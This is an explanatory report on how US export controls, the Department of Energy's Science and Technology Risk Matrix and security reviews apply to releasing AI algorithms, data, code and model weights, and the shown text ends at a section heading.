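# Export Controls and Security Reviews in the Release of AI Research

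## What AI research release means and who reviews it

Releasing AI research means making some part of it available outside the team that produced it. The release may be a paper, an algorithm, code, a dataset, a trained model, or online access to a model. Researchers release work constantly, usually without restriction. But some AI work has military or commercial value that governments want to keep from particular countries, and some could help people do serious harm. A release may therefore have to pass several checks, run by different people under different rules.

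In the United States, these checks fall into two groups. The first, sensitivity grading and export control, deals with the technology and where it is going. Grading gives a research topic a level that determines who may work on it and how its results may be released. Export control law requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain destinations, people or uses. The second group is security review, which assesses the harm a release could cause.

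### What a team can release

A competent reader can learn from a paper why a method works and try to rebuild it, but has to supply the programming, the data and the computing power. A journal can retract a paper, but retraction doesn't remove the copies people already have.

The Department of Energy's *Science & Technology (S&T) Risk Matrix* (2026), which grades research topics at the department's national laboratories, defines an algorithm as a mathematical or procedural recipe for solving a problem, one that exists independently of any data. Its example is gradient descent, a procedure for minimising a function step by step, which developers use to reduce a model's errors during training. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that basic learning algorithms are building blocks of every AI system and that developers usually share them openly.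 Nobody can recall an algorithm once it is published, though this hardly matters for the common ones.

Releasing code saves recipients from having to rebuild the program themselves. Source code, the text that programmers write, shows how a method works and lets recipients change it. Object code, the compiled form that a machine runs, lets them use the program but reveals much less about how it works. The team can delete its own online copy of either, but not the copies that others have downloaded.

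Training data, the examples from which a model learns, is harder to judge. Brockmann argues that raw data does not enable much, but that structuring, labelling and trimming it builds the makers' goals into the dataset. Someone who receives a well-prepared dataset therefore gets a good share of the work behind a specialised model and can train another one. A team cannot take back data it has released for public download, but it can stop further use of data that it keeps on its own server.

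Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and together with the model's architecture they make up the working model. Anyone who has both can run the model privately without paying to train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of training at hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on new examples. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a minority language or medical note-taking, but it can also remove the model's trained refusals to help with harmful requests.

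An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Most developers who publish weights don't release the training code or datasets, although people often call such models open source.

Developers most need to get a release right the first time when they publish model weights. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, and the *International AI Safety Report* considers this a real barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere. Developers also can't make users install a fix. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the misuse of open-weight models a matter of shared international interest because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse them.

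When a developer offers access over the internet, the model runs on the developer's own computers and users receive only its answers. Some developers offer this through a chat application, others through a programming interface (an API) that lets customers build the model into their own software, and a few let customers fine-tune the model without seeing the weights. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that the developer can still update safety filters, watch for suspicious use, revoke a customer's access, or shut the system down. Users keep whatever they have already obtained from the model, even after their access ends. Gated releases fall between open release and internet access, since the developer gives the weights only to recipients who meet its conditions.

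### Export, deemed export and dual-use

The main American export rules for AI research are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Under *Part 734*, which sets out their scope, a shipment or transmission out of the United States by any means is an export. Emailing private model weights to a colleague in Toronto is an export, and so is flying there with the weights on a laptop. Whether either needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use.

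Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, called a deemed export. BIS treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status. Laboratory staff can easily make a deemed export by accident. *Above EAR99*, guidance from Berkeley Lab, a Department of Energy laboratory in California, lists everyday examples such as lab notes, user manuals, software code and meetings that touch on controlled technology. The EAR's definition leaves out object code, so letting a foreign student run a compiled program is treated differently from showing the student its source code.

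These regulations also define "release" more narrowly than AI developers do. Under the EAR, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone exchanges technology or source code with a foreign person in speech or writing, which can happen in a single conversation.

Most transfers of AI models and data are intangible, as Brockmann points out, and therefore much less visible to the authorities than physical shipments. Some researchers may not realise that they are exporters. Access over the internet is even harder to fit within the definitions, because the user receives answers but never holds the model. BIS (2026) has issued an interim rule on a related problem, remote access to advanced chips and servers. According to a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote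 Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers advanced hardware in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule does not restrict access to models, although an export licence order did apply to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

"Dual-use" has two meanings, and people in this field switch between them without saying so. In export control, a dual-use item has both civilian and military applications. In AI safety and biology, a dual-use capability can be used for benefit or harm, whether or not the use is military. Zhang uses the term in the second sense, observing that the skills in biology, chemistry and programming that make advanced models valuable also seem to make them dangerous in the wrong hands. A model that helps a lone extremist troubleshoot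 a laboratory procedure is dual-use in this sense even if it has no military application.

### Two kinds of question

Berkeley Lab tells its staff that an export control review requires them to know the "who, what, where and why" of an export. They screen the recipient and destination, classify the item, and get a licence if it needs one. The classification also determines which agency they deal with. BIS handles dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, and the State Department handles items designed specifically for military use. The Treasury runs economic sanctions, which can block a transfer whatever the item is.

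The national laboratories grade research topics separately from export control review. They use the Risk Matrix, which sorts topics by their importance to American economic and international competitiveness and applies only to dealings with a short list of countries. Berkeley Lab reminds staff that the matrix is a department mandate, not an export control requirement. Graders and export officers still need roughly the same information: what the technology is, who will receive it, and where.

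A security reviewer wants to know what a system can do, whether it fails, and who could abuse it. Export officers consider use too. Brockmann describes catch-all controls, which require a licence even for unlisted software if it is headed for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. But the export officer examines the use that a particular recipient intends, while the security reviewer has to consider every use that the capability allows.

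An export officer can check a recipient's name against lists of restricted parties, which Berkeley Lab does with commercial software. Someone reviewing an open-weight release has no names to check, because anyone can download the model. Zhang proposes describing the possible attackers before testing the model, using six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money, and the time they are willing to spend. A test showing that a model doesn't help an amateur with a free weekend is weak evidence about whether it would help a well-funded group with two years.

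Responsibility for security review is much less settled than responsibility for export control. Often the developer alone reviews a model, under a policy it wrote itself. The *International AI Safety Report* compares a dozen of these policies, which vary considerably. Meta's framework says not to release a model that reaches its "high" risk level, while NVIDIA's calls for an independent committee to approve models at the top of a five-step scale. Governments also test models. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this work. Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) rate audits with full access to a model among the most important techniques for deciding whether to release its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which surveys open-weight models across several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted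 standard for when or how developers should release advanced ones openly.

### How one model can pass and fail

Suppose a university team trains a model that finds exploitable flaws in source code. The team did the work openly, no sponsor can veto publication, and the team wants to post the weights for anyone to download.

Research intended for open publication falls outside most export controls, as does most software that is freely available to the public, so the team usually needs no licence and the export officer has little to do. Anyone can download the released model, including foreign rivals.

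The security reviewer's job is harder because language models are now very good at finding software flaws, which helps defenders but can also help attackers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Anthropic's own scans found more than 29,000 candidate flaws in important software projects over six months. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet shipped to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

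The recipient may not need much skill, either. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience spent six hours using two free AI models and found a critical flaw in a plugin that more than 40,000 websites use. Otto reported the flaw, but others who find one this way may not.

That story could help or hurt the university's case for release. If free models can already do this, the team's model may add little danger. Reviewers call this added danger "marginal risk", and showing that it is low is a fair defence of many releases, though the *International AI Safety Report* warns that small increases can add up to a large one. If the team's model is clearly better than what people can already download, a cautious security reviewer would probably reject the open posting, even though the weights had passed export control. The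 reviewer would probably suggest hosted access instead, or a gated release to people who maintain software.

In a hypothetical case, a company funds a university project under a contract that forbids publication. A doctoral student arrives from abroad, and a colleague spends an hour explaining the source code to the student. Because the team has accepted a restriction on publishing, the exemption for open research does not apply. If the code is on the control list for the student's country, the explanation is a deemed export and the university needs a licence for it. A security reviewer would probably approve the session anyway, because it involves one known person in a supervised laboratory.

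### The three risks in a security review

Security reviews examine what a model could do, for good or ill, when it works (dual-use capability), what unintended harm it causes when it fails (unreliable behaviour), and whether the safeguards hold against someone who sets out to do harm (deliberate misuse).

Some developers include part of this division in their own policies. Cohere, an AI company whose framework the *International AI Safety Report* compares with others, separates malicious use, such as writing malware, from harm in ordinary use, such as generating insecure code for a programmer who wanted secure code.

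The university's model could raise all three. Its skill at finding flaws is equally useful to someone repairing a program and someone breaking into it. It may also report flaws that don't exist. Anthropic acknowledges that open-source maintainers used to receive mostly "slop" from language models, and people still have to check what the better models find. Someone could also remove the model's refusals and use it to attack a hospital. Fixing one problem can worsen another. Training the model to make fewer mistakes would save maintainers work, but it would also make the model more useful to intruders.

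## How the US Department of Energy grades AI research by sensitivity

The US Department of Energy's national laboratories do many kinds of AI research, often openly and with foreign colleagues. In December 2018 the department's Deputy Secretary signed a memorandum on international engagement in science, which led to the Science and Technology Risk Matrix. Existing rules covered classified information, military items, dual-use exports and nuclear technology, but the department also wanted to protect important new research that those rules missed. This could include a better battery or a cheaper way to train a model, either of which could be worth a lot to a foreign competitor.

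The matrix covers six fields: quantum information, high performance computing, machine learning and AI, batteries, bioscience, and particle accelerators. A committee of the laboratories' chief research officers revises it with the department. The revisions focused on biology in 2022, quantum technology in 2024 and AI in 2025. The current version took effect in April 2026.

The matrix applies to what the Department of Energy calls countries of risk, which are currently China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus. Belarus is a fairly recent addition, since the department's *Introduction to the Science & Technology (S&T) Risk Matrix* (2022) listed only the other four.

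University teams with a grant from the department go through a separate review, which Deputy Secretary Turk set out in *Department of Energy Research, Technology, and Economic Security Framework* (2024). Officials rate the technology risk of a funding call before they publish it. Before choosing applicants, they check them for risks such as undisclosed foreign funding and ties to organisations on government lists. Under the framework, foreign birth or citizenship isn't a risk factor in itself, but at the laboratories, citizenship of a country of risk is enough to require extra approval for a red topic.

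### Red, yellow and green

The Department of Energy classes a technology as red, or restricted, if it could do significant harm to critical US interests were a laboratory to share it with a country of risk without vetting and approval. The sensitivity must concern economic or international competitiveness. A yellow topic could become red or calls for extra vigilance, and the department compares the category to a watch list. Green topics have no such sensitivity. Basic science and early technologies are often green.

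Graders go by what a technology can already do rather than the performance its researchers hope to reach. The department expects most early prototypes to stay out of the red category. It suggests using technology readiness levels as a guide, which describe how far a technology has come from a basic principle to a working system. In the accelerator tables, for example, basic research at levels 1 to 4 is green, and several technologies turn yellow at level 5 or 6.

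The department doesn't argue for this rule at length, but it makes sense. A competitor would learn little from a proposal for a faster model but could save years of effort with a working model. Researchers also promise large improvements in many funding proposals, so grading by ambition would rate a lot of ordinary work red.

Many AI topics graded yellow, which is lower than red, are methods "expected to" bring an improvement. A promising method can therefore be graded yellow before anyone has shown that it works. Under the notes on quantum technology, research that promises a transformational gain might likewise be yellow, but a red grade generally requires a demonstration.

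The public version of the matrix lists only green and yellow topics, with no red column. Berkeley Lab tells its staff in *Research Data Security* that the unmarked version leaves out information about restricted topics. Outsiders therefore can't see exactly where an AI project turns red.

The matrix's second appendix, which gives background on each field, includes a few red examples. Joint design work with a computer company on unreleased chips is red, but usually turns green once the product is on sale. Laboratory work on unreleased commercial crop lines is also red.

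### The AI topics in each grade

The AI section covers fundamental technology, data and models. Some advances improve AI in general, such as a new model architecture. Others use AI to do something new in another field, such as a model that replaces a slow battery simulation. Graders defer to the battery section for work like the battery model, because judging the work's economic value requires knowledge of batteries.

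The table lists the topics in the public version. Inference means running a trained model. Data distillation usually means condensing a large dataset into a smaller one that still trains a model well. A surrogate model approximates a resource-intensive simulation or experiment while using fewer resources. An agentic system carries out tasks with some independence.

| Topic | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|
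| Algorithms | Basic research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish, with no foreseeable harm to US commercial interests; research that a funding agreement makes public | Algorithms trained on yellow data or tailored to it; algorithms and architectures applicable to yellow fields that should reduce time, data or energy needs, with significant economic interest; data distillation that should cut the resources for building derived models in yellow fields by an order of magnitude |
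| Software | Implementations of green algorithms | Implementations of yellow algorithms; code for commercially important hardware, such as the latest AI chips, that should improve training or inference by an order of magnitude |
| System libraries | Standard development, debugging and adaptation to new hardware | Improvements that should cut the cost of AI in yellow fields by an order of magnitude |
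| Data | Data already available in its current format, unless its field grades it yellow or red; data that existing agreements make open | Data that its field grades yellow, and any collection derived from it |
| Data curation | Standard methods with no tailoring to yellow or red data | Methods tailored to yellow data; methods that should produce a dataset an order of magnitude larger in yellow fields |
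| Generative models | Models of green data | Models of yellow data; models with yellow output; models that enable yellow capabilities |
| Surrogate models | Approximations of green simulations or experiments | Approximations of yellow simulations or experiments |
| Agentic systems | Agents that work only in green fields | Agents with targets to explore and operate in yellow fields |
| Standards | Standards for green fields | Standards for yellow fields; data standards for commercial AI that bring an order of magnitude improvement |

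Most of these topics are yellow because of the field they apply AI to. The only two exceptions are fast code for commercially important hardware and data standards for commercial AI. A generative model of green data is normally green, however large it is. The public tables set no limit on a model's size or on the computing power used to train it.

General advances are harder to grade. Suppose a laboratory invents an architecture that halves the cost of training any model. Because it applies to every field, it is "applicable to" yellow fields, and a literal reading would make it yellow if the economic interest is significant. It is also basic research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish, but that can make it green only if publishing it would cause no foreseeable harm to US commercial interests, which a grader could argue either way.

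The row on agents may soon apply to many projects. Dille (2026), in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*, reports that the department is already deploying agents across its laboratories and working toward a broader network. An agent that moves between fields could start in a green one and end up in a yellow one, so the entry for green agents requires that they work only in green fields.

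The Department of Energy's older AI tables, from 2022, were simpler and organized mainly by use, with headings such as control systems, societal applications and national security. In both versions, AI research that trains on restricted data is itself restricted. This is the clearest publicly visible route to a red grade.

### Where graders have to use judgement

The Department of Energy holds that steady, expected progress in AI is better made in public because the whole field then moves faster. Graders should consider controls when they expect one of the matrix's fields to make a large jump that could bring a lasting economic advantage. Signs of such a jump include much larger datasets and much faster training.

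The department lets graders judge how large an improvement in AI performance must be. An order of magnitude usually means a factor of ten, but in the AI section it can mean less, because doubling performance might be as ground-breaking for one problem as a tenfold gain is for another. The quantum tables are much more specific. Demonstrations of devices with up to 2,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, are green, and some system designs with up to 20,000 are yellow. Without similar thresholds for AI, two laboratories could easily grade the same method differently.

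Graders also have to watch for emergent capabilities, where a model produces knowledge well beyond what went into it, because a model can then deserve a higher grade than its training data. The appendix gives two examples from materials science. In the first, experts spend years on a model and a series of experiments to find a handful of promising materials, and the work is green unless the materials themselves are sensitive. In the second, a system instantly produces equation of state data, which describe how a material responds to pressure and temperature, for unknown or highly valuable materials. Demonstrating that capability may justify a yellow grade.

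Something similar can happen when a team assembles a complete system from open parts. The department compares this to airport security, where research on X-ray scanners is generally open but the exact settings at a checkpoint are secret. In AI, research on a single method of attacking or defending a model is most likely green. A security product that combines existing methods, and that someone might deploy or sell, should be yellow or red to the extent that sharing it would reveal what the system can do.

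At Berkeley Lab, a researcher planning new work asks the division director for an initial decision on its sensitivity, and the director brings in a specialist if necessary. The laboratory also makes this check when it reviews new research agreements, hiring and foreign travel. Most of its research isn't restricted, but a project's grade can change as the work matures, so researchers have to notice when this happens to their own projects.

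### Dual-use risk, unreliable models and misuse

The AI part of the appendix excludes most of what a security review would cover: "By design, the matrix does not consider security concerns, such as dual-use technologies". It also excludes the effects of incorrect or deliberately biased models. Graders therefore don't have to consider whether an AI model could help someone do harm or whether its answers are reliable.

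The AI part doesn't name deliberate misuse. A deliberately biased model comes close, but that involves tampering with a model rather than using a sound one to commit a crime. The department lists AI safety, attacks on models and defences against those attacks as fundamental AI research that laboratories study and may have to grade. It doesn't ask graders to test a model's own safeguards.

The Department of Energy tells everyone who uses the matrix to consult other guidance as well, including guidance on classification and export control. The AI part doesn't direct graders to any particular review of dual-use risk, reliability or misuse. The computing section is slightly better on a related problem, because it refers the risks of system software with deep access to a machine to the laboratory's cybersecurity plan. A green grade for an AI model means that its release shouldn't cause the United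 States to lose a competitive advantage, but the grade doesn't measure the model's safety.

Biology is an exception that doesn't fit well with the sentence about design. The bioscience section has its own AI table, with keywords that include toxin design, pathogen design and misuse. Using AI to discover new chemical reactions is graded green. Applying such a system to reactions with significant dual-use applications is yellow if the setting resembles real operations or production. The same goes for AI systems that detect pathogens. The table's notes warn that AI can reduce the skill and time someone needs to create a dangerous pathogen.

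Some safety research is yellow in this table while similar work on capabilities is green. A benchmark or automatic grading system is green if it measures a model's scientific ability but yellow if it measures the model's risks. Developing safeguards against misuse is also yellow when the work concerns national security. The department doesn't explain why, but a good test of whether a model can help design a toxin probably contains some of the knowledge it tests for.

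Even in bioscience, a yellow grade means only that the laboratory should watch the project and consider who has access, not that the project gets a safety review. Graders should also know and apply the best practices of other bioscience researchers, though the matrix doesn't list them.

### What a grade changes for a project

A green project continues under the laboratory's existing rules. For a yellow project, each laboratory decides how to monitor the work and whether to write an access management plan. The laboratory may also train researchers and managers on what they can share with people from countries of risk.

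A red project must have an access management plan that describes the restricted work and names the scientist responsible for it. The plan also explains how the laboratory will protect the intellectual property before publication and whom it will notify. The laboratory must monitor the project for as long as it lasts. Berkeley Lab also requires a dedicated data management plan.

Once the researchers start writing a manuscript, they should mark it "CUI//SP-S&T Matrix". CUI stands for controlled unclassified information, which isn't secret but which the government must, or may choose to, protect. The marking comes off when the laboratory approves the paper for release. The Department of Energy treats the marking as temporary because it intends the work to be released eventually.

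The department's policy is inconsistent about work done before the manuscript. The 2022 version treated red areas as controlled unclassified information from the start. The main text now exempts the research itself and relies on the access management plan to protect it. But the first appendix, which lists the related orders, still describes restricted information as controlled, probably because the wording is left over from the older rule. A laboratory that followed the appendix would put tighter controls on notes and code than the main text requires.

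The Department of Energy's Order 241.1C, *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2024), sets the rules for releasing finished work. It covers papers, presentations, theses, technical reports, datasets and software, but not drafts, preliminary analyses or messages to colleagues. Model weights aren't on its list of products, so a laboratory has to decide whether to treat them as software, data or something else.

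Laboratories must check these products for several kinds of protected content before release:

- classified information and sensitive nuclear information
- export-controlled information
- personal information
- inventions that someone could patent
- information related to nonproliferation and national security

A reviewer could block the release of a dangerous model under the last heading if the model contained protected information. But the reviewer looks for content the laboratory must withhold, and the order doesn't require anyone to test what a released model could do.

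For restricted topics, the laboratory must have its own review and approval steps. Before publication, it must also notify the office that funded the research and the office that oversees the laboratory, although the matrix only recommends notifying the funding office. OSTI, the office that collects the department's research results, traces the notification requirement in its *DOE O 241.1C Requirements and Guidance* to changes the Deputy Secretary made to the matrix in June 2023. The order requires only notification and doesn't explicitly give either office a veto.

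But the order also requires laboratories to make results available without unnecessary delay and peer-reviewed articles public as soon as they appear. A team with a red topic must therefore protect its inventions and send its notices before the journal publishes the paper.

A red grade also affects collaboration and travel. An entity from a country of risk can't sponsor or join a restricted project unless the responsible Under Secretary grants an exemption. Staff planning official travel to one of these countries must check whether the trip involves a restricted topic.

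The department keeps revising the orders behind these rules. It announced new operating directives for the laboratories in August 2026 (*Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations*, 2026). Berkeley Lab already lists later versions of the orders on sponsored and cooperative research than the matrix does, so a research team should check the current text before relying on the appendix.

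### The order of controls

Sherin, then a senior adviser to a laboratory director, ranked the labs' controls from strictest to loosest in *Research Security at Department of Energy Labs* (2023). Classified work comes first, followed by export-controlled work, the Risk Matrix, and finally fundamental research, which has few restrictions.

In 2026, the Department of Energy still uses the matrix for research that classification and export control don't already cover, and graders must check those stricter rules in any case. Topics can move from the matrix to export control. In September 2024, new export controls covered some quantum computers, materials and cooling systems, and the department then removed the overlapping entries from the matrix. If export control expanded to more AI technology, some AI topics could be removed in the same way, and their absence wouldn't mean that they were free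 to share.

For some people, the order of strictness differs from the ranking. The deemed export rule exempts US permanent residents, but the department's access rules exempt only US citizens, so a Chinese citizen with US permanent residency still needs extra approval for a red topic. For people with several nationalities, the laboratories apply the rules for whichever country faces the most restrictions, while export officers go by the most recent nationality.

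### Approval for a national of a country of risk

Sherin described four steps for a national of a country of risk who wants to work on a restricted topic, and they survive in the current access order, the Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026):

1. The laboratory and the department's local office decide whether the topic is restricted. The local office must also agree to go ahead, or the request ends there.
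2. The laboratory explains in writing how the access would benefit the United States, and the request goes to the responsible offices at headquarters.
3. The department's counterintelligence office vets the person.
4. The responsible Under Secretary, or someone that the Under Secretary has chosen, makes the final decision.

The department recommends submitting the request at least 45 days before the person is due to start. It calls the whole process an enhanced review. Enhanced vetting is only the counterintelligence part, according to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions for DOE O 142.3B Change 1*, which covers the previous version of the order.

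People who already had access when the department issued the new order on 31 March 2026 don't need a new review until they next renew that access, when their laboratory will check their work against the current matrix. Access for nationals of countries of risk lasts two years at most, so the new grades could take that long to apply to everyone.

A red grade also affects people from other countries, though less. Berkeley Lab's *Sensitive Subjects* explains that restricted topics count as "sensitive subjects", and anyone who isn't a US citizen must go through a review before working on them. For a Canadian, the counterintelligence office has to run a records check, and access lasts two years instead of up to four, but the Under Secretary doesn't need to approve it.

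Sherin also described an exemption for work at the department's user facilities, which give outside scientists access to equipment such as particle accelerators and supercomputers. The 2026 order keeps this exemption and spells out its limits. The person must be doing research under a user agreement, at a facility that belongs to one of three named offices. Laboratories run by the National Nuclear Security Administration don't qualify. Exempt users skip the matrix review, but the other access rules still apply.

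The exemption matters for AI because supercomputer users may be training models. A visiting team from a country of risk could get computing time without anyone checking its project against the AI tables. The laboratory still screens foreign users and requires secure logins. The Department of Energy recognises that a large share of time on one of its biggest machines can bring a competitive advantage even when the calculations aren't sensitive.

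The biggest change since Sherin's account is a ban at some sites. Citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea can no longer enter Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore or Sandia, apart from areas open to the public. The ban also covers nuclear weapons plants and sites that support naval nuclear propulsion. It applies to all research topics, including those graded green. The ban doesn't cover Belarus. The Secretary of Energy or the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration can waive the ban for an individual, but must certify to Congress that doing so serves national security.

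The news agency IANS reported in *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) that the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee urged the Energy Secretary to curb Chinese nationals' access to the laboratories. The senators cited department figures of more than 5,000 visits in the 2025 fiscal year and have introduced a bill, the GATE Act, to limit access. Such limits would make the grades less important, because no one would have to decide whether a person barred from the laboratories could work on a particular topic there.

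### One project in three grades

The red AI topics aren't public, so it is easiest to follow a project through all three grades by looking at its data. Suppose a team at a laboratory outside the nuclear weapons complex is building a model that predicts a crop's traits from its genes. The team includes a Chinese postdoctoral researcher and a Canadian engineer.

In the first year, the team trains the model on public collections of plant genes. Both the data and the model are green. The Chinese researcher still had to complete a questionnaire and pass a records check to work on site, because those rules apply to nationals of countries of risk at every grade. After the laboratory's usual checks, the team publishes its paper and code together. If the team has documented its plan to publish, it can discuss the results remotely with a colleague in Shanghai without filing an access request.

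In the second year, a seed company provides results from field trials of plants it hopes to sell. Field tests of this kind are graded yellow, so a model trained on the results is yellow too, even if the code is the same. Nobody has to leave the team. The laboratory decides whether to write an access management plan and may brief the team on what it can share. The project leader should also start considering what to do if the work turns red. The department recommends this for battery research, where a yellow grade gives a project time to find other work for people from countries of risk if necessary. The paper can still go through the normal checks, perhaps with a closer look at any invention worth patenting.

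In the third year, the company gives the laboratory the genomes of its best unreleased lines to assess. These lines are ready to grow at scale, and a foreign company that obtained them could profit from years of breeding work. The Department of Energy rates this kind of assessment red, along with any model trained on the restricted data.

The laboratory now has to write an access management plan. The Chinese researcher's access request described the earlier work, so the laboratory would have to submit a new one and take it through all four steps. Until the Under Secretary approves it, the researcher can't use the new data or the model trained on them. The Canadian engineer needs a records check and gets a shorter period of access. Neither can rely any longer on the exemption for information the team plans to publish, because it doesn't cover sensitive subjects.

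The department accepts, at least for batteries, that one project can have green, yellow and red activities at the same time. If the laboratory takes the same approach here, the Chinese researcher could keep improving the method on public data and publish the results. The team would need to keep the two datasets and the two trained models separate.

The paper on the unreleased lines takes longer to publish. The team marks the manuscript as controlled as soon as it starts writing. The laboratory files any patents, approves the release and notifies the two offices. It then removes the marking, and the journal can publish the paper for readers in any country, including China.

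## How export law classifies algorithms, training data and model weights

An export officer classifies an item by applying four tests in order. The first is whether the item is subject to the rules, and the second is whether it is on a control list. The third is whether an unlisted item is software "specially designed" for a listed item, or technology "required" to make one. The fourth is whether the recipient or intended use makes a licence necessary for an item that isn't otherwise controlled. Governments wrote these tests with goods such as machine tools and aircraft parts in mind, and the tests are awkward to apply to a file of model weights.

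Much of the wording comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agrees common lists of dual-use goods and munitions. The lists take legal effect only when a member writes them into its own law. The Arrangement published an updated set on 5 December 2025, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), an export control bulletin from the University of Liège. The EAR include many Wassenaar entries, add entries specific to the US, and define the key terms at much greater length.

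### Is the item subject to the rules?

Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the American rules cover everything inside the United States and everything of American origin, wherever it is. They also cover some foreign products, usually those with more than 25% controlled American content by value, or more than 10% for a few heavily sanctioned destinations. A French company that builds controlled American software into its own product could therefore need an American licence to sell that product abroad.

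The Export Administration Regulations don't cover items that another agency alone controls, such as those on the State Department's US Munitions List. They also exclude most published software and information, as well as any information that doesn't meet their definition of "technology".

The definition of technology is broad. *Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration, defines it as information that someone needs to develop, make, install or operate an item, or to maintain, repair or refurbish it. The information can take any form, including models, formulae and tables. Wassenaar defines it as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product" and also lists models as an example. Brockmann, in his SIPRI paper, concludes that algorithms, training data and trained models could conceivably all count as technology.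 The drafters put "models" between diagrams and formulae, so they probably weren't thinking of neural networks, but the wording doesn't exclude them.

BIS defines software more narrowly than technology, as one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium. Training code clearly fits this definition. A dataset isn't a program, so it either counts as technology or falls into neither category. Weights are harder to classify because they are numbers that a program reads, but they determine almost everything the program does.

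If an item passes this first test, BIS has authority over it and the officer has to continue, but the item doesn't necessarily need a licence.

### Is it on a control list?

Each entry on the American dual-use list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. According to *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the first digit is the category, the letter is the product group, and the next three digits identify the type of item. In 4E091, for example, 4 stands for computers and E for technology. A D in place of the E would mean software.

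Anything subject to the rules but not on the list gets the label EAR99. BIS can also give an item a temporary code while it decides whether to create a permanent entry.

For AI, the list mainly covers hardware. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean 2025), a law journal article, found that the few existing controls on AI software were narrow and applied only to niche, closed-weight AI. The list has had no entry for model weights since November 2026. An officer classifying an AI model therefore usually looks for a connection to another item on the list, such as an aircraft or a sensor.

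A developer who can't classify an item can ask BIS to do it. The reply gives the item's code, but the developer can't rely on it as a ruling that the item is subject to the regulations. IAPS tested a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, on such questions, and it combined the control list with definitions from another part of the regulations. IAPS found the results promising but noted that the acceptable error rate is zero and that checking a classification takes as much work as making one.

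### Is it "required" technology?

Each control on technology is tied to a particular listed item and covers only the technology "required" for that item. BIS limits "required" technology to the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions".

BIS illustrates the definition of "required" technology with a product that is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. With production techniques A, B and C, a manufacturer can reach only 399 MHz, but adding D and E brings the product up to the 400 MHz threshold. The manufacturer needs all five techniques, but only D and E count as required technology.

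The same reasoning excludes a lot of AI work. A standard learning algorithm may be essential to a listed system, but it isn't what takes the system past the threshold.

Some entries on the Commerce Department's control list set no performance threshold. BIS gives the example of certain military aircraft, which are listed because their makers specially designed them for military use. Any technology peculiar to making such an aircraft "for military use" therefore counts as "required", however minor it is. Unpublished information about a small image-recognition system for the aircraft could qualify even if the system isn't especially accurate.

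### Is it "specially designed" software?

Wassenaar members control some software by its technical parameters, and they also control software "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. SIPRI's Brockmann notes that states interpret this phrase differently, so the same program might need a licence in one country but not in another.

The American definition of "specially designed" has two stages. The first covers items whose developers gave them properties peculiarly responsible for a listed performance level or function. It also covers software merely because it is used in or with an item that the list specifically names.

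The second stage releases some of what the first one caught. The most important release for AI covers general-purpose software that developers made without knowing of any particular product, or type of product, that would use it. Another covers software they knew would work with both listed and unlisted products. An image-sharpening program intended from the start for both a listed thermal camera and an unlisted one could qualify.

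At the first stage, an item isn't specially designed merely because it could perform a listed function. BIS gives the example of a garage door opener, which sends a coded signal that makes another device act and so could in principle be used to set off explosives. The opener isn't specially designed for that purpose because it lacks the range and advanced encoding that detonation equipment usually needs.

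### Do the recipient or the use trigger a licence?

Catch-all controls apply to items that are not on a control list. The internationally shared versions cover weapons programmes and embargoed militaries, and the American ones go further. Cremean explains that even an unlisted item of American origin remains subject to controls on its end use and end user.

End-user controls rely partly on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that can't receive specified items without a licence. BIS changes the list often. The Chaudfontaine Newsletter reported that one amendment in October 2025 added 26 entities and 3 addresses, mostly in China.

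BIS has also tried to extend its controls to affiliates of the companies on its lists. It issued a rule to do this in September 2025 and suspended it that November for a year. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. While the rule is suspended, an exporter doesn't need a licence under it to send weights to an unlisted affiliate, though other rules may apply.

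BIS can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter telling it that it now needs a licence for specified exports, even if the list has no entry for the item.

Catch-all controls depend heavily on what the exporter knows, so they work reasonably well for a contract with a named customer but not for published weights.

### Four examples

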